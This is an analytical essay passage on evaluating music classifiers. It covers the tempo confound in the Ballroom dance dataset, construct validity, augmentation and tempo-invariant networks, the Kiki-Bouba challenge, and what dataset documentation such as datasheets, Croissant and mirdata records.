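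Sturm and colleagues allow criteria about the basis of a decision, such as requiring a system to estimate tempo from how often notes start. It is harder to say how to check such a criterion, because they describe a system as a function from recordings to descriptions. Two systems that give the same answer for every recording in the set RΩ are the same function, even if one follows rhythm and the other tempo. A specification can restrict which measurements the feature extractor E passes to the classifier, but the classifier can still combine them in an unwanted way.

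One solution is to replace "for the right reasons" with a requirement on pairs of recordings. For the rhythmic pattern, it would be

S(r) = S(r′), where r′ is the recording r at any other tempo within the stated limits.

For competition music, S(r′) would have to be empty whenever the tempo of r′ is outside 84 to 90 BPM. An evaluator can test both requirements without looking inside the system. A system that always outputs "Waltz" would meet the first requirement, so the specification also needs examples that are not waltzes.

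These requirements apply only if RΩ includes the altered recordings. A shop that sells dance music at standard speeds could limit RΩ to its own stock and reject the slowed waltz as an unfair test. That would be a reasonable defence, but the shop could then make no claim about waltzes at other speeds.

The formalism gives little help with building a dataset. Sturm and colleagues define real-world performance as the score a system would get on all of RΩ, and acknowledge that they do not show how to build a dataset that would estimate it well. Without a clear music universe, Ω, there may be nothing to estimate. Sturm and Flexer ask what a random sample of "sad" music would be when nobody has defined sad music. Most statistical tests assume random sampling, so a vague music universe also weakens calculations that look rigorous.

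The success criteria should also state how large an improvement must be. Sturm and Flexer cite research on music similarity in which statistically significant differences between algorithms were too small to matter to users.

### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to computer systems. They distinguish a construct, the abstract idea, from its operationalisation, and warn that people who treat the two as the same will have trouble noticing where they differ.

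Even height involves such choices. Hair and shoes usually don't count toward a person's height, but both can matter to somebody designing a doorway. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. Similarly, whether tempo counts as part of a waltz depends on the purpose of the measurement.

The work can be divided into four steps. Researchers start with the background concept, which is everything that people mean by "waltz". They then choose an explicit definition, such as one of the three specifications. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, calls this definition a systematized concept and defines measurement error as the difference between it and the observed score. Next, the researchers operationalise the definition as recordings, labels and a score. Finally, they validate the score by looking for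 evidence that it measures the concept they defined.

The third step can ruin a task even when the earlier steps are done well. Turnbull and colleagues built a system that describes each song with ten different words from a list of 174. According to Sturm and colleagues, when a song's ground truth did not have exactly ten words, Turnbull's group added or removed words at random to reach ten. If listeners had chosen six words for a song, its ground truth would contain four random ones. A listener who knew the right six and guessed the rest would match only about six of the ten.

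More data can correct some errors of measurement but not others. Jacobs and Wallach write a measured height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the person's true height and εₙ is the error of the nth measurement. With a good ruler, the errors average out to zero, so the mean of many measurements approaches h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles does not remove that error, just as more recordings from the same shop do not remove Ballroom's tempo confound.

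Separating the construct from its operationalisation also helps clarify disagreements. Two researchers who disagree about whether to find the bars of a waltz from changes in loudness or from note onsets want to measure the same thing, so data can show which method works better. If they disagree about whether the slowed recording is a waltz, they want to measure different things, and accuracy figures can't resolve the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many debates about fairness are of this second kind, although the participants treat them as debates about formulas.

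One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. This definition includes innocent people who are arrested and leaves out people who commit crimes but escape arrest. So even if the program predicted arrests perfectly, we would not know how well it predicts crime.

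For validation, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists several components of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. The right-hand column below applies them to a system meant to recognise the rhythmic pattern of the waltz.

| Component | What to ask about the waltz system |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the recordings cover the whole definition, including waltzes without drums? |
| Convergent validity | Do its scores agree with other tests of the same ability, such as patterns from a drum machine? |
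| Discriminant validity | Do its scores also vary with something else, such as tempo? |
| Predictive validity | Do its scores predict related results, such as whether musicians can use it to find waltz patterns? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do its answers fit what musicians already believe about waltzes? |

Under the last row, apparent errors can count as supporting evidence. Dixon and colleagues expected a program that measures rhythmic patterns to confuse Viennese and ordinary waltzes, and theirs often did. These confusions are mistakes according to Ballroom's labels, but if the two dances often share a pattern, a program that never confused them would probably be using tempo.

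### Building the specification into the data

Engineers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of its recordings, a technique called data augmentation. To teach a system the rhythmic pattern of the waltz, they could add a copy of a waltz recording with its tempo changed to 78 BPM and label it "Waltz". If the system is meant to recognise competition music, they could add the same copy without that label. Deciding whether to label the copy means choosing a specification, even if nobody has written one down.

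Sturm suggests adding many time-stretched copies to Ballroom, or bringing all its recordings to the same tempo. He asks whether a system would then learn rhythmic patterns or only appear to by using another cue, but he does not answer the question.

The first suggestion may not be enough. Suppose engineers stretch every recording by up to 15% in either direction. Copies of a waltz at 87 BPM then range from 74 to 100 BPM, and copies of a quickstep at 204 BPM range from 173 to 235. These ranges don't overlap, so tempo still separates the two dances. For a cha cha at 124 BPM and a tango at 128, the ranges are 105 to 143 and 109 to 147, so tempo barely distinguishes them. Stretched copies therefore mainly help with dances that already have similar tempos.

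Bringing every recording to 120 BPM would remove tempo as a cue, but it would mean speeding the waltz up by 38% and slowing the quickstep down by 41%. Time-stretching by that much can leave audible traces. These would differ between the dances, so a system could learn to recognise the stretching, a new confound, instead of the rhythm. The engineers could check for this by testing the system on new performances played at 120 BPM that needed no processing.

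A balanced collection that includes waltzes at many tempos and other dances at the usual waltz tempo avoids the problem. In the coin game, a small share of such examples made the failure much rarer, but we cannot infer from the game how many waltzes a music system would need.

Another option is to remove the tempo from the measurements before training, as Peeters did using annotated tempos. Without annotations, the result depends on how well a program estimates the tempo.

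None of these changes forces a system to use rhythm, because one that receives the full sound could still rely on the instruments. If instruments must not matter either, the data must also include the same patterns played on different instruments.

In other benchmarks, removing one cue has often left another, such as the inaudible rumble in GTZAN or the clues in the wording of PianoBench's questions. A system trained on a tempo-balanced version of Ballroom would therefore probably rely at least partly on cues other than rhythm, but the experiment is still needed to test this.

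### A network that stores rhythm separately from tempo

Engineers can also build an invariance into the system. Di Giorgi, Mauch and Levy did this for tempo in *Downbeat Tracking with Tempo-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Their task, finding downbeats, depends on recognising rhythms at different speeds, though it is not dance classification.

An ordinary convolutional network learns a set of short patterns, slides each one along the recording and measures how well it matches at every moment. If it has learned a rhythm at 87 BPM, the pattern no longer fits when the music slows to 78, so the network has to learn the rhythm again at the new speed. The network that Di Giorgi and colleagues designed learns each pattern only once, as 64 points spread over four beats. A fixed calculation, which training does not change, then stretches the pattern to 25 different tempos. The length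 of a beat at each of them is

τⱼ = 0.25 × 2^(j/8) seconds, for j = 0, 1, …, 24,

which covers 240 BPM down to 30 BPM. When a waltz slows by 10%, the best match moves a little more than one step along this scale, but the stored pattern stays the same.

The network's earlier layers, which detect the starts of notes, could have undone this by learning fragments of rhythm at particular speeds. Di Giorgi and colleagues therefore limited these layers to a quarter of a second of sound at a time, the length of one beat at 240 BPM.

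A test of the tempo-invariant network used 160 four-bar drum patterns, each produced at 27 tempos from about 71% to 141% of the original. This network and an ordinary one were trained on the original tempos only, then tested on all 27 with different drum sounds. They were scored by F-measure, which is high only if a network finds most of the downbeats and reports few false ones. The ordinary network fell from 0.89 in training to 0.54 in the test, while the tempo-invariant network scored 0.89 in both. The new drum sounds are unlikely to explain the fall, since both networks were tested with them.

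They also trained a version of the ordinary network with extra copies about 2.7% faster and 2.7% slower than the originals. This helped, but the network still did best near the tempos it had been trained on. The test is weak evidence about wider augmentation, because even a waltz slowed by 10% would be about four of these steps from the original.

On real music, the invariant network did worse than the ordinary one on its training recordings but better on Ballroom and GTZAN, with half as many parameters. This suggests that patterns learned at one tempo are useful at others. The drum experiment is more tightly controlled, but it used the same 160 patterns for training and testing, so it measures how well the networks handle new tempos, not new rhythms. Neither experiment shows what the invariant network would use to name dances, and it could still learn to recognise the sound of a bandoneon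 instead of the rhythm.

Tempo invariance would also be the wrong design for some tasks. For example, Di Giorgi and colleagues say that a ballroom dance may have one precise tempo, while tempo is irrelevant to instrumentation. Their network retains tempo information because it outputs how likely a downbeat is at each of the 25 speeds. A builder could therefore ignore that information to recognise the waltz pattern, or use it as a rough check on whether the music suits a competition. The speeds are about 9% apart, so deciding whether the music falls within 84 to 90 BPM would need a finer measurement.

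### Music that a program defines

People can disagree about how to define a real dance. Sturm and Collins avoided this problem in *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge* by inventing two kinds of music, Kiki and Bouba, and defining each with a computer program that composes it. The names come from psychology, where they refer to a spiky shape and a rounded one. Kiki is fast and chaotic, with percussive sounds, passages that speed up and wild sections that Sturm and Collins call "freak outs". Bouba resembles a slow funeral march for choir, with few chords and a lot of echo. The programs can compose a piece about a minute long every second, so researchers can have as many recordings as they like, with no doubt about the labels.

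Sturm and Collins then built a system they consider unacceptable. It counts how often the sound wave crosses zero in short stretches of a recording, computes the mean and variance of these counts, and finds the most similar training examples. They trained it on 250 pieces of each kind, and it made no mistakes when tested on another 500 pieces.

They reject it as a solution because people describe music by its rhythm, harmony or timbre (the character of the sound), not by zero crossings. But bright and noisy sounds tend to cross zero more often, and bright sounds are part of their definition of Kiki, so the system may have learned a crude version of one attribute. The stronger objection is that an acceptable system has to check a piece against all the attributes.

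Sturm and Collins define two kinds of music by ten attributes, including form, rhythm, harmony and echo, and the two kinds differ in every one. A system that reliably recognised any one of these differences could get every label right. So although they have perfect ground truth and unlimited data, their standard test cannot show which attributes a system has learned.

The same programs could provide a better test, because they can already generate mixtures of Bouba and Kiki. An experimenter could combine the harmony of Bouba with the percussive sounds of Kiki. The identification task allows the answer "neither", which would be right for such a piece. The zero-crossing system has only two labels, so it would get the piece wrong. Generating such a piece is much easier than finding real music that combines the attributes of two genres in the required way.

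In 2014, Sturm and Collins knew of no acceptable solution to any of their tasks. This shows that someone may have a complete definition and still not know how to build a recogniser. A recogniser has to infer the rules from the sound their programs generate, which is a different and often harder problem than generating sound from the rules.

Sturm and Collins expect sceptics to object that music from a program has little to do with real music, and they answer that trained composers wrote the programs. They also accept that a finished Kiki-Bouba system would probably be useless for real genres, and say that the aim is to learn how to build systems that listen. This justifies drawing conclusions from a method's failure more than from its success. There is little reason to trust a method with "Rock" if it cannot learn two precisely defined kinds of music from unlimited examples, but a method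 that can learn them may still fail on real genres, which have no fixed list of attributes and keep changing.

### Specifying a concept that resists definition

People often use machine learning because they cannot write down the rules for a concept, and anyone who could define a waltz completely might not need it. Sturm himself writes that recognising musical style defies the explicit definition that algorithms require, and asks why a system should learn what experts could tell it. He has a point about competition music, where a stopwatch is enough once somebody has identified the dance. The Kiki-Bouba results weaken the objection that a complete definition makes learning unnecessary, because the definition there is complete and learning from examples could still be useful.

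A full definition is too much to ask for many concepts, but a useful specification can contain much less. A musician who cannot define a waltz can still say that a waltz for solo piano is still a waltz, that a march at 87 BPM isn't, and that moving the microphone doesn't change whether a recording is a waltz. Each statement excludes some of the rules that fit the training labels. For example, requiring the label to stay the same between 75 and 105 BPM excludes a rule based on tempo alone, provided that the tests also include other dances at those speeds.

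A specification can even leave every label undefined if it names somebody who can decide which one applies. In 1997, Dannenberg and colleagues built a system to help a computer accompany an improvising musician. It had to recognise eight ways of playing, such as "lyrical", "frantic" and "syncopated", from five seconds of sound, and respond in less than five seconds. They did not define any of the styles. They needed a performer who could produce each one deliberately and consistently, and who could therefore also say whether the system was right.

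Sturm and colleagues consider this a model use case, partly because Dannenberg and colleagues tried the system in a live performance. Its laboratory scores were too optimistic, but requiring more confidence before it answered reduced the false alarms. The solution worked because the system served one person. With several performers, the specification would need a rule for cases where one player calls "frantic" what another calls "syncopated".

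A partial specification, like an intervention, protects only against the cues that somebody has thought of. A system that recognises waltzes by their string orchestras would pass every test of tempo and fail only when somebody added a test with solo piano.

It is also harder to say what must not matter for a community's genre. The group may care about a band's history, the language of a song or the decade of its recording, and outsiders cannot rule these out in advance. Some exclusions are still safe, because no account of rock makes it depend on sound below 20 Hz, the format of a file or whether another copy of the track is in the training set. These exclusions would have been enough to expose several faults in GTZAN, even though nobody had defined its ten genres.

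The use case can allow for disagreement within the group about a recording. The vocabulary V can contain numbers as well as words, so the task could be to estimate what share of the group would call the slowed waltz a waltz. An answer of 60% could then be exactly right, while either "Waltz" or no label would misrepresent a large part of the group.

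## What should dataset documentation record, and does it help?

Anyone who downloads the Ballroom dataset can see which recordings are labelled "Waltz", but not which of the three specifications the label follows. To interpret a system's score on the dataset, they need to know what the creators meant by the word, who applied it and what else in the recordings predicts it. Documentation can supply this information if its authors know it and later users read it.

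### Describing annotated music

Peeters and Fort (2012), in *Towards a (better) definition of the description of annotated MIR corpora*, made an early proposal for describing music collections annotated for music information retrieval (MIR). In their view, the collections were harder to use and share because they lacked descriptions of what the laboratories had annotated, how they had done it and who had done the work. They saw no harm in each laboratory having its own concepts, methods and file formats.

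Marchand, Fresnel and Peeters (2015), in *GTZAN-Rhythm*, followed this proposal when they marked the beats and downbeats in GTZAN's 1,000 recordings. The table shows some of the fields they filled in and what the same fields would contain for Ballroom's dance labels.

| Field | Beats in GTZAN-Rhythm | Dance labels in Ballroom |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the annotations | People annotated every recording | A ballroom dancing website |
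| Definition of the concept | Positions of the downbeat, the beat (a quarter note) and, in some tracks, the eighth note | None from the website |
| Annotation rules | A program marks the beats and downbeats, and a person corrects them | Unknown |
| Annotators | Two practising musicians who are also researchers | Unknown |
| Agreement | Measured on part of the collection | Unknown |

The definition is the weakest of the GTZAN-Rhythm entries. It equates the beat with a quarter note, but a recording comes without a score, and one listener may tap twice as fast as another. The other fields partly make up for this. A reader can see from the rules that the annotations may be biased, since a beat tracker similar to the program used for the first draft could have an advantage wherever the annotators left a doubtful beat unchanged. The annotators also divided the work sensibly, each taking half of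 every genre, so that no genre reflects only one person's habits.

To measure agreement, both people annotated the same 50 recordings, five from each genre. Their beats matched with an F-measure of 90.7%. A second measure, AMLt, also accepts tapping at half or double speed, and it gave 94.9%. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably about which pulse to count. If one person taps exactly twice as fast as the other, all of the slower person's beats have a match but only half of the faster person's do, so the F-measure for that recording is

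2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%.

About six such recordings among the 50 would be enough to produce the difference between the two figures. Both figures may be too high if the two people corrected the same program's output, because they would agree wherever neither changed it.

Agreement between annotators matters because a program's score depends on whose annotation is treated as the ground truth. *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music* cites a 2016 study by Balke and colleagues in which the scores of melody-finding programs varied substantially depending on whose annotation was the reference. Without an agreement figure, readers can't judge whether a program with a two-point lead is better or merely matches one annotator's habits. MIReS's *Musically relevant data*, part of a research roadmap from the early 2010s, describes checks of annotator agreement as rare in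 music research.

Even high agreement between annotators wouldn't show which rule they followed. Two dancers could agree about every rumba in a collection because both judged by tempo.

The proposal also includes a field for a unique identifier. MusiClef, a collection of data on popular songs, has one identifier for the version from a 2012 contest and another for the larger version that followed. Ballroom needs separate identifiers too, because the two 2004 papers count the waltzes and rumbas differently and Sturm merged two of the eight labels. An accuracy "on Ballroom" may therefore refer to any of three sets of labels.

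### Questions for the creators of a dataset

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed a much longer list of questions for datasets of any kind. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They recommend that creators read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans.

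Several of the questions concern the intended concept. Creators explain why they made the dataset, what task it was for, what the labels are and how they obtained the data. They also say what larger set they sampled from and whether the sample represents it. For Ballroom, the answers would have shown that the task concerned rhythmic patterns, the labels were names of dances, and the recordings came from a website for dancers. A reader who knew that dancers practise at fixed speeds could have suspected from these facts alone that a system could use tempo to predict the labels.

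Gebru and colleagues give a worked example of dataset documentation for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person when nobody has controlled the pose, lighting, clothing or image resolution. This description nearly lists the properties that must not affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that they vary independently of the right answer. For instance, if two photographs of one person often came from the same event, a program could match the clothes instead of the faces.

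None of the datasheet questions directly covers which other properties predict the labels. The closest is whether anything about the dataset's composition or collection might affect future uses, with examples about unfair treatment, financial harm and legal risk. A creator who already had tempo in mind could mention it there, but the question wouldn't prompt anyone to measure it. Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it.

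Other schemes are more detailed on some points. Gebru and colleagues credit Bender and Friedman, who proposed data statements for language datasets, with suggesting that creators record the labellers' native language or socioeconomic status. The equivalent for Ballroom would be recording whether the labellers were competitive dancers, teachers or shop staff. This information would help to predict whether they would still accept a waltz at 78 BPM, but it would not show what else predicts their labels.

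The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for the source, method and dates of collection, with options such as surveys, downloads from websites and existing datasets. It also has separate fields for the data that the creators kept and the data that they collected but left out. For Ballroom, these would list any excerpts that the researchers discarded but not the rumbas that the website never stocked, even though the website's selection is the more likely cause of the tempo confound.

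*AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard for datasheets. A clearly stated purpose scores one point, a vague one scores zero and a missing one scores minus one. The scorecard is a reasonable way to find empty or careless entries. But the Ballroom dataset would get the full point for the sentence "This dataset is for recognising rhythmic patterns", even if a system could also predict the labels from tempo.

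### What conferences and lawmakers require

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now requires some of this documentation for submission. In 2026 it renamed its datasets and benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets", explaining that evaluation should itself be an object of scientific study. In the call for papers, it expects authors to state which claims their contribution supports, under which assumptions and with which limitations. Anyone submitting a new dataset like Ballroom would therefore have to state whether a high score supports a claim about rhythm, about dance or only about one website's labels.

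Authors must also submit a Croissant file. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes Croissant as the metadata standard for machine learning datasets, with a structured format that software can read and check. The basic fields describe the data and how they are organised. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimal set of fields for information such as limitations, potential biases and intended use.

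Of these, the field on limitations comes closest to a warning about confounds. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, authors list the tasks they did not design the dataset for and the conditions under which they expect it to fail. For Ballroom, one such condition would be music outside the usual tempo of its dance. But authors can list only the failures they expect, so the field is useful for finding confounds only if someone has already looked for them.

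Hosting sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face generate the basic Croissant fields automatically, and authors add the rest. This makes sense because software can list files and label names but can't determine what a dataset's creators meant by "Waltz". Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate datasheets, because they hoped that writing the answers by hand would make creators reconsider how they were building the dataset. Authors who complete a form just before a conference deadline may still inform later users, but they no longer have time to collect different recordings.

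The conference enforces these rules unevenly. The organisers may reject a paper without a full review if reviewers cannot access its data, while Vanschoren and colleagues write only that the track will flag a submission without the new fields. The track also provides a validator, which checks that a file is complete and correctly formatted but cannot check whether a statement about rhythm is true.

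*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) works towards a stricter format, a formal specification that lists the dataset, task, methods and metrics separately. Separating the dataset from the task would suit Ballroom, whose recordings are used for naming dances, estimating tempo and finding beats. The metrics the paper lists are running time, accuracy and efficiency, none of which shows what a program based its correct answers on.

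Article 10(2)(d) of the European Union's AI Act contains a related requirement for systems classified as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to formulate assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. For example, a provider might have to write that it takes past hiring decisions to represent ability, an assumption that an outsider could then dispute. However, a provider can write down an assumption without testing it, and a program that names dances would normally fall outside this rule.

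### Does documentation change what people do?

Much of the support for datasheets is about adoption. Gebru and colleagues report that researchers had published datasets with datasheets, and that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying them internally. From this they conclude that datasheets had already begun to increase transparency and accountability. Adoption shows that people are willing to write datasheets, but not that anyone who read one chose a different dataset, ran another test or made a more modest claim. Gebru and colleagues report no experiment on this. Vanschoren and colleagues expect the new NeurIPS fields to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions, but also give no measurements.

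While developing their questions, Gebru and colleagues worked with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved them to the relevant stages of the work and reworded questions that invited a plain yes or no. People might also avoid a question about confounds if it came at the end of a form. It would be better placed next to the question about labels, where the creators have to think about who applied them and how.

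After Sturm published GTZAN's faults in research papers, about three quarters of the publications that measured accuracy on the dataset did not mention them, and most of the rest dismissed them. The dataset's download page had no warning, so this case does not test whether dataset documentation helps. It shows that publishing the faults in papers was not enough, and a notice on the download page might or might not have worked better.

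An experiment could settle this. Suppose researchers all receive the same recordings and labels, and a randomly chosen half also receive an entry that names tempo as a rival cue. Everyone trains a system and writes down what its score shows. The organisers then count how many in each group checked for tempo or limited their claims. If 25% do so without the entry, which is about the share of GTZAN papers that mentioned its faults, and the entry raises this to 50%, each group needs roughly

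(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.25)² ≈ 55 people

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a modest number for a large conference or a university course. The result would show only whether people act on a warning that is correct and right in front of them, which is the most favourable case for documentation.

Documentation also has to be useful enough to justify the work and risk involved. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets will always take time, and that they may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. In music, Ballester (2025) describes annotating and releasing a collection as substantial work even before anyone considers its effect on users. A short entry with the few facts needed to interpret a score may therefore be more useful than a long form that people leave half empty.

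### How mirdata describes Ballroom

Many researchers now get datasets through software that downloads and reads the files, so the description in that software may be the only one they see. mirdata is a Python library that does this for music datasets. As of September 2025, it called Ballroom the "Ballroom Rhythm Dataset" and recommended it for beat tracking, tempo estimation and rhythm analysis. For each track, a user could load the sound, the tempo, and the time and bar position of every beat, but the listed attributes did not include the name of the dance.

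Most of this is adequate for beat tracking, but the description incorrectly lists ten dances, including slow foxtrot and paso doble, which are not among the eight labels in the original dataset. The suggested citation is a 2006 comparison of programs that estimate tempo. The 2004 paper by Dixon and colleagues, which explains the original interest in rhythmic patterns, appears only further down in a list of background reading, so a user who follows the suggested citation will miss it.

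mirdata's account of the annotations matters more for anyone who studies the tempo confound. According to the description, the annotations are based on the tempo guidelines for each dance, and people corrected the output of a beat tracker by hand. The description presents this as a guarantee that the annotations reflect each dance's characteristic rhythm. But a tempo guideline does not contain a rhythm. If the annotators used the guidelines to decide whether to count fast or slow, the tempo they wrote down already contains information about the dance.

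The description has no warning that tempo predicts the dance, perhaps because mirdata doesn't present dance classification as a use of the dataset. But Metacreation lists a collection of 698 excerpts, almost certainly the same Ballroom recordings, with eight genres as well as tempo and beats. A researcher could take the genres from Metacreation and the word "rhythm" from mirdata, and conclude that a genre score measures rhythm recognition.

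### A model entry for Ballroom

The following entry is for people who want to use the dataset to classify dances.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 698 excerpts of about 30 seconds with eight dance labels, from 2004. Papers should state whether they merge the two kinds of waltz. |
| Intended concept | Repetitive rhythmic patterns, regardless of tempo. Several dances may share a pattern. |
| Origin of the labels | Names of dances from a website that sells music to dancers. Its labelling rules and the agreement between labellers are unknown. |
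| Known rival cues | Annotated tempo alone reproduces 82.3% of the labels, and tempo estimated by a program 51.7%. Loudness statistics that ignore the order of events reproduce about 55%. Some instruments occur in only one dance. |
| Open questions | Whether recording quality or shared artists and albums also predict the labels. |
| A high score supports | The system reproduces this website's labels on similar recordings. |
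| A high score does not support | The system recognises rhythmic patterns, or can name dances at unusual tempos or in music from other sources. |
| Tests to run | Score a tempo-only program on the same test set. Stretch all test recordings by the same amount, with pitch shifts as a control. Play each pattern at other dances' tempos. Test on music from another source. |

The entry lists conclusions without calling Ballroom good or bad, so a shop that wants to sort its own stock could read the same entry and accept tempo as a cue.

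The entry should include both tempo figures. A system that receives the annotated tempo must score well above 82.3% to show that its other measurements contribute much. A system that works from sound alone could score above 51.7% just because it estimates tempo better than the program used in 2004. Readers given only the 82.3% figure might treat a score of 70% as poor, while readers given only the 51.7% figure might take it as evidence that the system uses more than tempo.

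Most of the information in the table took little work to obtain. The tempo-only program needed just one number for each recording. The creators of any new dataset could similarly train a simple program on one suspicious property at a time and report the highest score. Conferences could require this score as they now require a statement of limitations, and other researchers could check the score, which they can't do with the statement.

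### What an entry cannot do

Documentation can include a confound only after somebody has found it. GTZAN's creator could have filled in every field honestly in 2002 and still left out the sound below 20 Hz, because nobody had yet tried to predict genres from it. An empty field for rival cues is therefore ambiguous, since the creators may have looked and found none or may not have looked. Recording each test with its result partly solves this, because readers can see from an entry such as "Tempo alone: 82.3%. Recording quality: not tested" which cues still need testing.

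People find confounds after a dataset is released, so somebody has to keep its documentation up to date. Gebru and colleagues ask who maintains a dataset, whether it has a list of errors and whether other people can contribute to it. By the time confounds are found, outsiders often know more about the dataset than its creators do. Sturm, who did not make GTZAN, identified most of its artists and titles. Marchand and colleagues distributed his list with their beat annotations, so anyone who downloads those files can avoid putting the same artist in both the training and test sets. Their description mentions the controversy over GTZAN's genre labels but not its repeated recordings, which can also affect a beat tracker's score.

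Documentation also cannot stop later users from renaming the task, as several have done with Ballroom. A unique identifier would let readers trace a paper back to the original entry, but they would still have to look it up. Gebru and colleagues accept that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse.

A new name can be justified, because the same recordings may suit a task the creators never considered. But the new task needs its own list of rival cues. When a program estimates tempo, tempo becomes the target instead of a confound. The program might instead recognise a tango by its bandoneon and report about 128 BPM, the usual speed for a tango. Stretching the recordings would also expose this, but here the correct answer changes with the tempo, so a program that kept giving the same answer would fail.
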